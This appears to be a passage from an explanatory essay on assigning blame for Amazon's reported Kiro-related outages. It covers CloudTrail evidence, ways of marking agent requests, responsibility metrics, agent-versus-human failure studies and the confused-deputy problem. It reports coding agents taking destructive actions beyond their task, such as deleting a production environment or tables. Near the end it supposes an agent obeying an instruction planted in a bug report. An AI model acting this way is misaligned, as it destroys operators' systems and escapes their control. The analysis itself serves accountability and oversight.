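Amazon's staff and its press office described AI's part in the March outages differently, and the usual technical record might not have shown which account was right. On AWS, that record is CloudTrail, which logs the requests that people and programs make to a cloud account. An entry shows what happened and whose permissions allowed it, but usually not who chose the action.

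### Reading a log entry

Suppose the order-tracking page from the earlier example goes down after a rebuild, and the company checks CloudTrail to find out why. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* lists the fields a record can contain. Several describe the action: `eventSource` identifies the service (Elastic Beanstalk), `eventName` the request (RebuildEnvironment), and `requestParameters` the environment. `eventTime` gives the time AWS completed the request, which may be long after anyone decided to make it.

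The `userIdentity` field is the most relevant to blame. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, a request made under a role is logged with the role's name and a session name, a label supplied when a person or program takes on the role. Since several people can share a role, the session name may be the only clue to who was using it. Administrators can also require a "source identity", which names the original user and stays in the log even if that user switches roles.

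Some session details can mislead. One records whether the user logged in with a second device, such as a phone. An agent that inherits the engineer's session also inherits this detail, so the log entry for a deletion that no person chose can show that a person passed a security check, perhaps hours before the deletion.

The two remaining fields describe where the request came from. An agent on the engineer's laptop has the laptop's network address, so `sourceIPAddress` can't distinguish the agent from the engineer. The `userAgent` field names the program that sent the request ("agent" here is a networking term unrelated to AI). In a sample entry in AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, it gives the version of AWS's command-line tool and the command. But coding agents often use the same tool as people. The tool also adds a session ID, which could help investigators group commands. However,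 Classmethod's *Trying Out Disabling the Session ID with the AWS CLI Environment Variable* (2026) reports that users have been able to switch it off since July 2026.

### The same rebuild by an engineer and by an agent

The table compares three entries for the same rebuild. Ana is a fictional engineer with the role ShopOperator, and ShopAgent is a role her company created for its agent.

| Field | Ana at her keyboard | Agent using Ana's role | Agent with its own role |
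|---|---|---|---|
| Action | RebuildEnvironment | RebuildEnvironment | RebuildEnvironment |
| Role | ShopOperator | ShopOperator | ShopAgent |
| Session name | ana | ana | fix-order-page |
| Source identity, if required | ana | ana | ana, if the agent took on its role from her session |
| Network address | Ana's laptop | Ana's laptop | Ana's laptop, or a server that hosts the agent |
| User agent | AWS command-line tool | AWS command-line tool, sometimes with a marker | Whatever program the agent used |

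Unless the agent leaves a marker, the log entry for a command Ana ran herself looks the same as the entry for one an agent ran using her role. Timing can help, because an agent can send thousands of requests in seconds. But an ordinary script can do that too, and a rebuild takes only one request, so there may be no burst of requests to find.

A separate role for the agent is much more informative if only the agent can use it. If Ana can also use the ShopAgent role, the company still has to find out whether she typed the command.

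### Ways of marking an agent's requests

AWS has introduced several markers for requests from agents. According to AWS News Feed's *Controlling AWS API Calls from Amazon Q Developer* (2025), Amazon Q Developer adds identifying text to the user-agent field. A company can use this text to let the tool read data but not change it. However, a user called ymhiroki reported in *AWS_EXECUTION_ENV not propagated when executing shell scripts containing AWS CLI commands* that the marker was missing when the tool ran a script file containing an AWS command. The software added the marker only if the command it was about to run contained "aws", and the command to start the script didn't.

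Servers that AWS runs for agents provide a stronger marker, because AWS attaches it and whoever makes the call can't fake it. These servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. AWS launched four of them in preview at its December 2025 conference, and InfoQ (2026) lists Kiro, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the agents that can use the main one. If Ana's agent sends the rebuild through that server, the log entry still shows her role, but the server's name appears in the fields for the caller, the network address and the user agent.

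However, according to a post on AWS's security blog, Kiro and Claude Code can also run ordinary shell commands, which go straight to AWS under the developer's permissions and carry no MCP marker. The marker is therefore good evidence that a request came through an agent's tools, but investigators can't infer from a missing marker that a person made the request.

A company can also fail to log the marked requests. AWS classifies requests passed on by its MCP servers as "data events", which it logs only if the customer turns on logging for them. Without that logging, the company might find a record of the rebuild Ana typed but not of an identical one her agent sent through the server.

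Companies that run their own MCP servers can label a session with a tag such as "AccessType: AI". The tag appears in the log entry for assuming the role, and investigators must use the session name to match it to later actions. The company's own server code sets the tag, so its reliability depends on that code.

Delegated credentials let an outside vendor temporarily access a customer's account with the customer's permission. CloudTrail then records the vendor's account number alongside the customer's role. This would help identify an agent that a vendor runs for its customers, but not one that an employee runs on a laptop.

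Even a perfect marker would show only the route a request took, so the CloudTrail entry could be the same whether Ana had asked for a rebuild or only a small repair.

### The prompt, the commands, the approval and the role

The company needs Ana's prompt to find out what she asked for. According to Kiro's *Logging user prompts*, an administrator has to switch on prompt logging. Kiro then saves prompts and responses, with the user's ID and the time, in the company's own storage. For free and individual users, Kiro stores this content in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

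The agent's command history would show what it did between the prompt and the rebuild, including whether it tried a smaller repair or checked that it was working in production. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes how Claude Code can export its activity to a company's own systems. But Niemi, writing for the log-analysis company Elastic, notes that companies have to turn this export on, and that by default it hides prompts and the details passed to each tool. A company that turned it on without changing those defaults might learn that the agent ran a command just before the outage, but not which command.

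Approval records can show how an action was approved. Anthropic logs whether each action was accepted or rejected, and whether the decision came from a setting, an automated check, a user's permanent choice or a user's choice on that occasion. A shared ID connects everything that followed from one prompt, so investigators can reconstruct the sequence. The log doesn't show whether the user read the command before accepting it.

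AWS also logs requests to the service that manages permissions. Those entries could show who broadened a role and when, which would be the best evidence for Amazon's claim that a misconfigured role caused the December outage. But somebody may have made the mistake long before the outage, and a company that hasn't set up long-term storage can see only recent events in CloudTrail, so the entry may no longer be available.

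The company decides how long to keep most of these records, because they go into storage it controls. In the Kiro case, Amazon was both the agent's vendor and its user, so it probably held whatever records existed, as well as the postmortem it hasn't published. Outsiders don't know whether those records included the engineer's prompt.

### Finding the responsible step

Even a complete record can be hard to interpret. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark Who&When to test whether language models can find the step that made a group of AI agents fail. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems that were trying to answer questions, often ones that required web searches or reading files.

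The benchmark uses a version of the but-for test. Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replacing the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, and letting the later steps adjust, gives a new run τ′. The original action was a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If a run contains several decisive errors, the benchmark takes the earliest as the answer.

Three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours reading the logs and labelling the failures, and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their initial labels. When Zhang and colleagues gave the logs to language models, the best method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best method for identifying the step where the error occurred was right 14.2 percent of the time. Accuracy on the step fell to almost zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

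Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. On short logs, which average nine steps, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52 percent of the time. On logs averaging 29 steps, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did best, at 39 percent. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82 percent of these longer logs, so models are now fairly good at identifying the agent but still often pick the wrong step. A coding agent's history can run to hundreds of commands, and such a guess alone is not enough to blame an engineer or an agent for an outage.

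The benchmark also can't show whether an agent or a person was at fault, because its answer is always an agent. In an outage, the decisive error may be a setting that somebody chose months earlier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out faults in the surrounding system, including mismatched permissions, before they blame an agent. Investigators can repeat the task with a different agent or environment and see whether the failure recurs. If the evidence still fits several causes, the right verdict is "unresolved".

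Adding people to the benchmark wouldn't fix this, because the rule of choosing the earliest error would often select a person's error over the agent's. If a narrower role would have blocked Kiro's deletion, the rule would select the misconfigured role only because somebody set it up before Kiro used it. That would help decide what to repair, but it wouldn't show that the person who set up the role was most to blame.

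### Asking the agent why

Ana could also ask the agent why it rebuilt the environment. Its answer would probably be fluent, but it would be weak evidence. The model generates an explanation the way it generates any other text, from the conversation so far and the new question, so the explanation may not match what led to the command. If Ana asks, "Why did you ignore my instructions?", the agent may apologize even if she never gave any relevant instructions. In a new session, the model may not have the earlier conversation.

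Zheng and colleagues found a related problem in seven small models. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the failing step from a model's internal activity as the model processed a log. For one model, Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48 percent of short logs, while the best prompting method found it in only 14 percent, so the model's answers left out information present in its internal activity. This is only indirect evidence about agents' explanations of their own actions, because the models were judging other agents' logs.

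Text that an agent generated before the rebuild is more useful than its later explanation, because no one had yet asked it to account for an outage. If the agent described the environment as a test copy, investigators could check which command output suggested that. They can also use the later explanation as a lead if they check it against the commands.

### What outside databases add

People without access to a company's logs may turn to public databases of AI incidents, which rely mainly on news reports. The OECD runs a monitor that collects and classifies incidents automatically. Its AI-generated entry on Kiro refers to "unauthorized changes", which neither Amazon nor the employees had alleged. Such changes are also technically implausible, because AWS would have refused an unauthorised request and logged an error.

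The entry also links "at least two outages" at AWS to Kiro, but the second reportedly involved Amazon Q Developer, and Amazon denied that it affected AWS. A separate OECD entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, attributes the March failures to AI-generated code and says they also affected AWS. It omits Amazon's denials of both claims.

The AI Incident Database entry on Kiro has a named editor, Daniel Atherton, and is much more careful. It uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" and links to Amazon's rebuttal, but it still lists Cost Explorer as one of the AI systems involved. Its machine-generated label of AI as the main cause is easy to misread, because the category records which entity is "presented as" the main cause, whether or not it was. The entry links to five reports, but at least three of them repeat the Financial Times' account, so they are not independent evidence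 that Kiro caused the outage.

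## Testing the claim that any tool could have caused it

Amazon's main defence of Kiro is that the misconfigured role was "the same issue that could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not)", or with a manual action. This defence does not depend on what the logs contain. It is correct as a statement about roles, because an over-broad role would also have let an engineer or an ordinary script delete the environment.

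But Amazon drew a stronger conclusion, that the cause was "not AI". This could mean that AI can't have caused the outage because it could also have happened without AI. That reasoning is mistaken, since AI can cause an outage that something else could also have caused. Or Amazon could mean that an engineer working without an agent would have been about as likely to delete the environment. That may be true, but Amazon hasn't published the rates of such errors with and without agents that would be needed to check it.

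### Three necessary conditions

Taken together, the two accounts of the December outage give three conditions for it. Kiro chose a destructive fix, the role allowed it, and nobody had to give a second approval. Let D, R and N stand for these conditions, with a value of 1 if the condition held and 0 if it did not. The outage O is then:

O = D × R × N

All three conditions were present, and the outage happened. If any one of them had been absent, it would not have happened, so each condition passes the but-for test. If the employees were right about the deletion, "the agent caused it" and "the role caused it" are both true.

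For simplicity, the calculations below assume that a second approver would have refused the deletion and that the conditions were independent. But a second approver might have agreed, in which case the missing approval made no difference. And if the misconfigured role let the engineer skip a review, a correct role would have removed two of the conditions at once.

An over-broad role and a missing approval can exist for a long time without causing harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off their agents' approval prompts and whose machines held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued commands to delete production tables. The company lost no data because both tables were temporary, and the developers had just created them and planned to rebuild them. The permissions were as loose as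 in the Kiro case, and the difference was in what the agents deleted.

The result of a but-for test also depends on what we imagine happening instead. If Kiro had requested a status report instead of a deletion, Cost Explorer would have stayed up. If the engineer had done the whole job by hand, they might have typed the same deletion. So it is fairly certain that Kiro's *choice* was a but-for cause, but much less certain that the *use of an agent* was one. Amazon's argument is a reasonable reply to the claim that using an agent caused the outage, but it doesn't address whether Kiro's choice did.

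The agent can still be a cause of the outage even if a person was certain to make the same mistake. Suppose Ana's agent takes down the order-tracking page by rebuilding it seconds before a colleague would have entered the same command. A simple but-for test implies that the agent's command was not a cause, because the page would have gone down anyway. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern discuss a well-known similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. They count Suzy's throw as the cause because whether the bottle shattered would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown.

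Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, disagree and hold both throwers equally responsible, just as most people would hold two assassins who fire at the same moment equally responsible. But even on their view, Billy is responsible only if he throws. Nobody has suggested that anyone else was about to delete Cost Explorer's environment, and an engineer who merely could have done so is like a bystander who had a rock but didn't throw it.

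### Degrees of responsibility

The but-for test gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor being scored. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and scores 1.

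Each of the three conditions for the December outage was decisive as things stood, like each winning vote in the 6–5 election, so k is 0 and each condition scores 1. The scores need not add up to 1, so Amazon can show that the role scores 1 without lowering the agent's score.

The scores change if some of the conditions are redundant. Suppose Ana's company requires one approval for a rebuild, and two reviewers approve it. Neither reviewer is a but-for cause, because the other's approval would have been enough. If one had refused, the other's approval would have been decisive, so k is 1 and each reviewer scores 1/2. The agent's choice and the over-broad role still score 1. If the company had required both approvals, either reviewer could have stopped the rebuild, and each would score 1.

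If ten reviewers approve where one would have been enough, each gets a responsibility score of only 1/10. A company could therefore make every reviewer's responsibility look tiny by adding people who all say yes, even though adding them would not protect the page.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

The Shapley value divides responsibility into shares that add up to 1. Economists designed it to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who created it together, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). To apply it to an outage, an investigator adds the conditions one at a time, in every possible order, and notes which one completes the set needed for the outage. A condition's share is the fraction of orders in which it completes the set.

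Three conditions can be added in six orders. The outage happens only when the last one is added, so that one gets the credit. Each condition is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. Baier and colleagues instead ask which groups of people could have prevented the outcome by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. In the December case, any one of the three changes would have been enough, so the credit goes to whichever comes first in an order, and each again gets 1/3.

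With two redundant reviewers, there are four conditions and 24 orders. The first reviewer's approval is decisive in only two of those orders, where the agent's choice and the role come first and the other reviewer comes last. The first reviewer's share is therefore 2/24, or 1/12.

| Factor | Degree, no review | Shapley share, no review | Degree, two approvals where one would do | Shapley share, two approvals where one would do |
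|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's destructive choice | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| Over-broad role | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 |
| No second approval | 1 | 1/3 | does not apply | does not apply |
| First reviewer's approval | does not apply | does not apply | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Second reviewer's approval | does not apply | does not apply | 1/2 | 1/12 |

A factor that makes no difference in any order scores 0. An example is an engineer who was on call that day but could not have stopped the deletion. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also includes this property in its version of the measure.

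The shares depend heavily on how people count the factors, though. Someone could count the over-broad role as two factors, an administrator's mistake in setting it up and the engineer's mistaken belief that it was narrower. If both were necessary, there would be four necessary conditions, and the agent's share would fall from 1/3 to 1/4 although it had done the same thing. A vendor could shrink its product's share by listing more human errors, and a critic could enlarge it by combining them. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* cautions that such numbers may have no meaning in themselves, although they can rank causes. In the December case they can't rank the causes either, because all three conditions tie.

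### What the scores leave out

Neither score measures moral blame. Baier and colleagues deliberately leave out intent, values and norms, while Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. An engineer who could not see or change a role's permissions may get the same score as the administrator who chose them.

Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge in their degree of *blame*, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman who had it scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, but all ten score 1/10 for blame.

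We can do the same calculation for Ana, using invented probabilities. Before starting the agent, she thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that her role has access to production and, independently, a 1 in 20 chance that the agent will choose a rebuild. She knows nobody will review the command. Starting the agent would then have a 1 in 200 chance of bringing the page down, so her degree of blame is 0.005. If she should have checked the role first, she should have known that it had access to production, and her degree of blame rises to 1 in 20, or 0.05.

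Her blame is ten times higher if she had a duty to check, but the formula cannot determine whether she had one. That duty matters in the Kiro case because, according to an AWS spokesperson, the engineer believed the role had narrower permissions than it did. This belief is a poor excuse if checking was the engineer's job, but a good one if an administrator had assured the engineer that the role was safe.

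Reviewing this work in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) notes that people's causal judgements also depend on what they consider normal. That may be why the two sides picked different causes from the same set. Amazon described the role as what had gone wrong, while the employees stressed the lack of an approval that AWS would normally have required.

### "Could occur" and "equally likely"

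An engineer could have deleted the environment by hand if there was any chance at all of an engineer doing so. To find out how much difference the agent made, one has to compare how often agents and people do such things. Let RR, the relative risk, be the agent's rate of destructive acts divided by the human rate under the same permissions. The probability of causation is the chance that a destructive act by an agent would not have happened if a person had done the work:

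probability of causation = (RR − 1)/RR

*Causality and Association* (2007) gives the example of an exposure that makes a disease five times as likely. The probability that the exposure caused a given case is then 4/5.

For the outage, suppose that agents delete something important in 4 of every 10,000 sessions and people do so in 1 of every 10,000 (both figures are invented). RR is then 4, and the probability of causation is 75 percent. Of every four deletions by agents, one would have been expected if people had done the work, and three are extra. If agents and people both had a rate of 1 in 10,000, RR would be 1 and the probability would be 0.

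In both cases the same thing "could occur" with a manual action, but Amazon's defence would be very misleading in the first. In the second, it would be about as good as this kind of defence can be, though Kiro's choice would still have been a cause of the December outage.

The formula also needs some strong assumptions:

- Like must be compared with like. If engineers give agents the tedious clean-up jobs in which deletions are common, the agents will look worse than they are. If engineers keep the dangerous jobs for themselves, the agents will look better.
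- The agent must never *prevent* a deletion that a person would have made. Without this assumption, the formula gives only a minimum. For rare events, the upper limit in *The Probability of Causation* (2017) comes to 100 percent, so the first invented example gives a range of 75 to 100 percent and the second a range of 0 to 100. Agents and people could have identical rates and still make their mistakes in entirely different sessions.
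- There must be enough events. With one deletion by a person and four by agents in 10,000 sessions each, the difference could easily be luck. If the true rates were equal, at least four of five deletions would fall on the agents' side about 19 percent of the time.
- Nothing more specific must be known about the case. If a log showed that Ana had asked for a rebuild of that very environment, it would be much better evidence than any average.

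Courts have often treated an RR above 2 as enough to show that causation is more likely than not, since the formula then gives a probability above 50 percent. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this a conservative test if the comparison is fair. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) points out that an RR below 2 does not show that causation is less likely than not, because the true probability can be higher than the minimum the formula gives.

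### Surveys and vendors' figures

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 percent of senior engineering leaders in a survey said their organisation had had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, a company that sells debugging software, surveyed 300 leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Its result is the most alarming figure against Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools.

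This result measures what leaders believe, and it has no comparison group. A survey in 2016 could have found that nearly every outage was linked to code written by people. In a result more relevant to blame, 93 percent of the same leaders told Undo that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause, so AI tools may also be confusing the investigations.

Nolan cites two other vendors that do make comparisons. The code-review company CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code across 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, and the security company Apiiro found roughly ten times as many security issues among developers who used AI. Both companies sell protection against the problems they counted, and an issue in code doesn't necessarily cause an outage. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, an academic comparison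 by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), found that the AI code was simpler but had more high-risk vulnerabilities, while the human code had more maintainability problems.

### Studies that compare failure rates

Several large studies compare what happens to AI and human code changes after engineers propose them. Most count reverts, which undo an earlier change. A revert is a better sign of trouble than a style warning, but engineers also revert changes that never harmed a customer.

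*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) examines 3.52 million changes at Google from April 2025 to April 2026. Google's tools record which code comes from AI as engineers write it, so the researchers did not have to guess. The comparison of failures covers C++, a language common in systems where speed matters.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by five agents with 4,027 by people, from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it takes effect. Kraishan followed the accepted pull requests for 90 days and identified reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) from the messages on later changes to each pull request's most-changed file. Some of those reverts may have undone a different change to the same file, which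 could help explain the high human revert rate of 11.5 percent. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) compared individual saved changes by agents and people within the same projects and found human revert rates of 0.9 to 1.6 percent.

In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) ran a program over about 60,000 file changes in Python projects to find edits that could break other software, such as removing a function that other programs may call. They did not use reverts.

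*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) is the closest match to the Kiro case. It covers 349,156 pull requests that change files that tools use to create and configure cloud resources. A language model labelled a large sample of them by whether the change might destroy or replace something that holds data, such as a database. The table uses the figure for "silent" agents, whose work appears mostly under a developer's account, much as Kiro acted under an engineer's role.

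| Study | Event | AI rate | Human rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Revert, C++ at Google | not given | not given | about 0.9 |
| Tran and colleagues | Failed build, C++ at Google | not given | not given | about 1.3 |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days, OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% | 0.53 |
| Kraishan | Revert within 90 days, Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% | 1.26 |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Revert, Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.68 |
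| Khosravani and Mockus | Revert, OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 1.34 |
| Ferdous and colleagues | Potentially breaking change, all tasks | 3.45% | 7.40% | 0.47 |
| Ferdous and colleagues | Potentially breaking change, routine chores | 9.35% | 4.95% | 1.89 |
| Barrak and colleagues | Potentially destructive cloud change, silent agents | 4.5% | 8.5% | 0.53 |

On the whole, these figures favour Amazon, since most of the ratios are below 1 and none reaches 2. The last row would be particularly helpful to the company, but it is the weakest evidence because the sample that people used to check the language model's labels contained only three destructive changes. Barrak and colleagues call the result tentative. They also found that silent agents broadened permissions more often than people did, in 14.2 percent of changes against 9.8 percent, but could not rule out chance.

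The rates differ widely between agents and between tasks, which the averages don't show. If the comparison with people was fair, the formula gives a minimum probability of causation of about 21 percent for a revert of Devin's work and 0 for Codex's. In the study by Ferdous and colleagues, the minimum is 0 for all tasks together and 47 percent for chores. Kiro's reported task, to "resolve an issue", sounds more like a bug fix than a chore, and on bug fixes the agents made breaking changes about half as often as people (2.69 percent against 5.32). The table has no rates for Kiro itself.

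Nearly all of these changes also went through some kind of check before they could do harm. At Google, AI-generated changes failed to build more often and drew 1.92 times as many review comments that block submission, but engineers reverted them slightly less often. Tran and colleagues conclude that tests and reviewers catch the fatal errors. The December deletion had no second reviewer, so the lower revert rate is a poor guide to it. The higher rate of failed builds may be a better guide, though a failed build is very different from a deleted environment.

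Equal rates would not mean an equal number of outages, either, if developers make more changes with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months and compared each developer's work before and after they adopted AI. This is a stronger design than comparing AI changes with other people's, because it accounts for how careful each developer already was. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, but by April 2026 developers produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests and about 1.4 times as many reverts. The researchers warn that their measures miss incidents altogether.

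### Why nobody has the right figure

To test Amazon's claim properly, researchers would need to compare how often agents and people destroy things in production when given the same permissions. None of these studies does this, and it would be hard to do. Figures for people are often missing. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined a project written entirely by AI and found a fault in the program's own logic in 4 of 105 rounds of code generation. Its authors knew of no comparable figure for people, because developers rarely record mistakes they fix before saving their work.

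A company that searched its logs only for destructive commands, such as deletions, would miss some losses of data. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), 1,579 trials ended in a loss of data, and in 63 of them the agent had not successfully run any command that the scoring program classed as destructive. Nearly all of those 63 losses had an ordinary explanation, such as a command that wrote over existing data.

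Amazon is better placed than any outside researcher to make this comparison, because it has thousands of engineers, its own agent and the logs of both. But if it could not separate agents' requests from their operators' in those logs, it could not have calculated the rate of mistakes for either. Its statement that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI would then be true even if there were more.

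## Does granting permissions make a person responsible?

Amazon also has an argument for "user error" that doesn't depend on failure rates. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that "Kiro puts developers in control" because users configure what it can do, and called the December outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon seems to reason that people are responsible for what an agent does because it can do only what they allow.

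### The argument from permission

Amazon has never set the argument out in full, but it seems to run like this:

1. An agent can take an action on AWS only if its role permits that action.
2. A person gave the agent that role.
3. Whoever gives a permission is responsible for every use of it.
4. Therefore, a person is responsible for the deletion.

An agent can act only within its role, since AWS blocks everything else, and somebody gave Kiro that role. But the claim that giving a permission makes a person responsible for every use of it is weak.

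In a cloud account, "permission" means only that AWS will carry out a command, whereas in ordinary speech it means that somebody has agreed to the action. A hotel cleaner's key card opens every room on a floor, but the hotel hasn't agreed to let the cleaner search the guests' suitcases. Similarly, Ana's role lets her rebuild the order-tracking page in case she ever needs to, but that doesn't mean her employer has told her to rebuild it, any more than her employer has told her to delete everything she can.

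Amazon's account weakens the argument that granting permissions makes a person responsible. If the role had "broader permissions than expected", it allowed something nobody meant to allow. The remaining charge is that somebody was careless not to notice that the role was too broad. That may well be true, but anyone making the charge has to say who was careless and what they should have done, which Amazon has not done.

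A more modest premise is much easier to defend, namely that whoever grants a permission should take reasonable care to make it no broader than the work requires. Whether a person is to blame then depends on what they knew and what they could have done.

### The people behind the word "user"

Several people shaped what Kiro could do in December. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said the company's AI tools were "treated as an extension of an operator". Someone must have chosen or accepted that arrangement, and it was probably not the engineer who started Kiro.

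| Person | What they chose | What they could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever wrote the role | Which systems it reached | Leave out production, or leave out deletion |
| Whoever started the agent | The task, and the role the agent ran under | Use a narrower role, ask for a plan first, or do the work by hand |
| Whoever let agents inherit permissions | That AWS would treat an agent's commands as the engineer's | Give agents their own role, or require a second approval for their changes |
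| Whoever built the agent | How readily it generates destructive commands, and when it asks first | Make it try smaller repairs, or always ask before a deletion |

Most companies use an agent built by an outside vendor, but at Amazon the people who built the agent and the engineer who used it work for the same company. The engineer was a "user", but their own employer had supplied the tool, the access role and the rules.

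### Three engineers with the same role

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the traditional conditions for holding a person responsible. The person must have control over what they do, meaning they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. For accidents, what the person could foresee also matters. A driver near a school can foresee that a child might run into the road without knowing which one. Similarly, an engineer who gives an agent permission to delete things can foresee that it may delete the wrong one, even without knowing which command it will generate.

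Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each start an agent using a role with access to production, and each agent rebuilds a live page by mistake.

Ana had widened the role's permissions herself. On Monday an error about insufficient privileges blocked her work, so she added access to production, intending to remove it later. On Friday she started the agent. She controlled the role, knew what it could access and could have narrowed it in minutes, so she is to blame for taking the risk, although less than if she had ordered the deletion. With the invented odds used earlier, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives her a degree of blame of 0.05, the same as an engineer who should have checked the role and didn't. But knowingly taking a risk is usually worse than overlooking it, and the formula doesn't account for that difference.

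Ben used a role that an administrator had named "shop-test", and he didn't know that it gave access to production. He resembles the Kiro engineer as AWS described them. The misleading name is a fairly good excuse, though it would be much weaker if he had ignored a warning. He may also have used the role safely for a year because he never typed a command that affected production. The extra access became dangerous only when an agent began generating commands that Ben would not have considered. So a role can become riskier without anyone editing it, and the people best placed to foresee this are those who decided that agents would inherit it.

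Chloe knew the role was too broad and asked for a narrower one, but her company had none. She knew as much as Ana did but had fewer alternatives. She could have done the repair by hand or refused to do it, though that might have been much harder at some companies than at others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that if people can't properly oversee an agent, they should postpone using it. This is good advice for whoever runs Chloe's department, but it would be harsh to expect Chloe to enforce it alone. Most of the blame belongs to the people who gave her only one role to use.

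### The confused deputy

Engineers traced accidents to badly chosen permissions long before coding agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The story is about a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run.

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory so that it could save usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

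Hardy asks, "Who is to blame?" and rules out the code that wrote the output. It could not refuse every file in another directory, because users often had good reasons to name one. Its programmers could not have made it avoid SYSX either, because that name did not exist when they wrote the code. Hardy concludes that the code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. But nobody could have seen the danger without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Granting the permission was therefore a cause of the loss, but whoever granted it may have had a good excuse, so giving a permission is not enough to make a person blameworthy.

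Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy is a "capability", which identifies a file and gives the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

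Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) warns that AI agents will create many more confused deputies. Kiro was only a partial example. Like the compiler, it used a permission for an unintended purpose, but it had only the engineer's own permissions, whereas the compiler could do things that its user could not. If Ana wants her agent to work only on the test copy but her role also covers the live page, AWS cannot detect her intention from the agent's command. If the agent had a capability for the test copy alone, an attempt to rebuild the live page would fail, whatever command the model generated.

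A closer match would be an agent that reads a customer's bug report, finds an instruction in it to rebuild the page, and acts on it with Ana's permissions. Giving agents their own identities could cause the same problem. If a trainee with few permissions can instruct an agent with many, the trainee can use the agent to delete things that AWS would not let them delete directly. It would also be less clear who had authorised the deletion than if the agent had inherited its operator's permissions.

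### Power tools, employees, lent cars and dogs

People often compare agents to something more familiar, and the choice of comparison affects whom they blame.

Comparing an agent to a power tool puts the blame on the operator, but a power tool, unlike an agent, doesn't choose what to act on. Matthias describes the usual rule for machines: the operator is responsible if the machine worked as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it didn't. If someone burns down their house with an ordinary candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule works for candles because everyone knows what they are supposed to do. Nobody has as clear an idea of what a coding agent is supposed to do when an engineer asks it to "resolve an issue", so it is hard to say whether an agent that deletes something has malfunctioned.

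A manager who delegates work shares responsibility for it, even though the employee chooses how to do it. But a manager can ask an employee whether they understand why an instruction matters. Baum and colleagues also point out that agents lack the professional training and office culture through which people learn unwritten limits. A new engineer would probably know that deleting a live service is a last resort, even if nobody had mentioned it.

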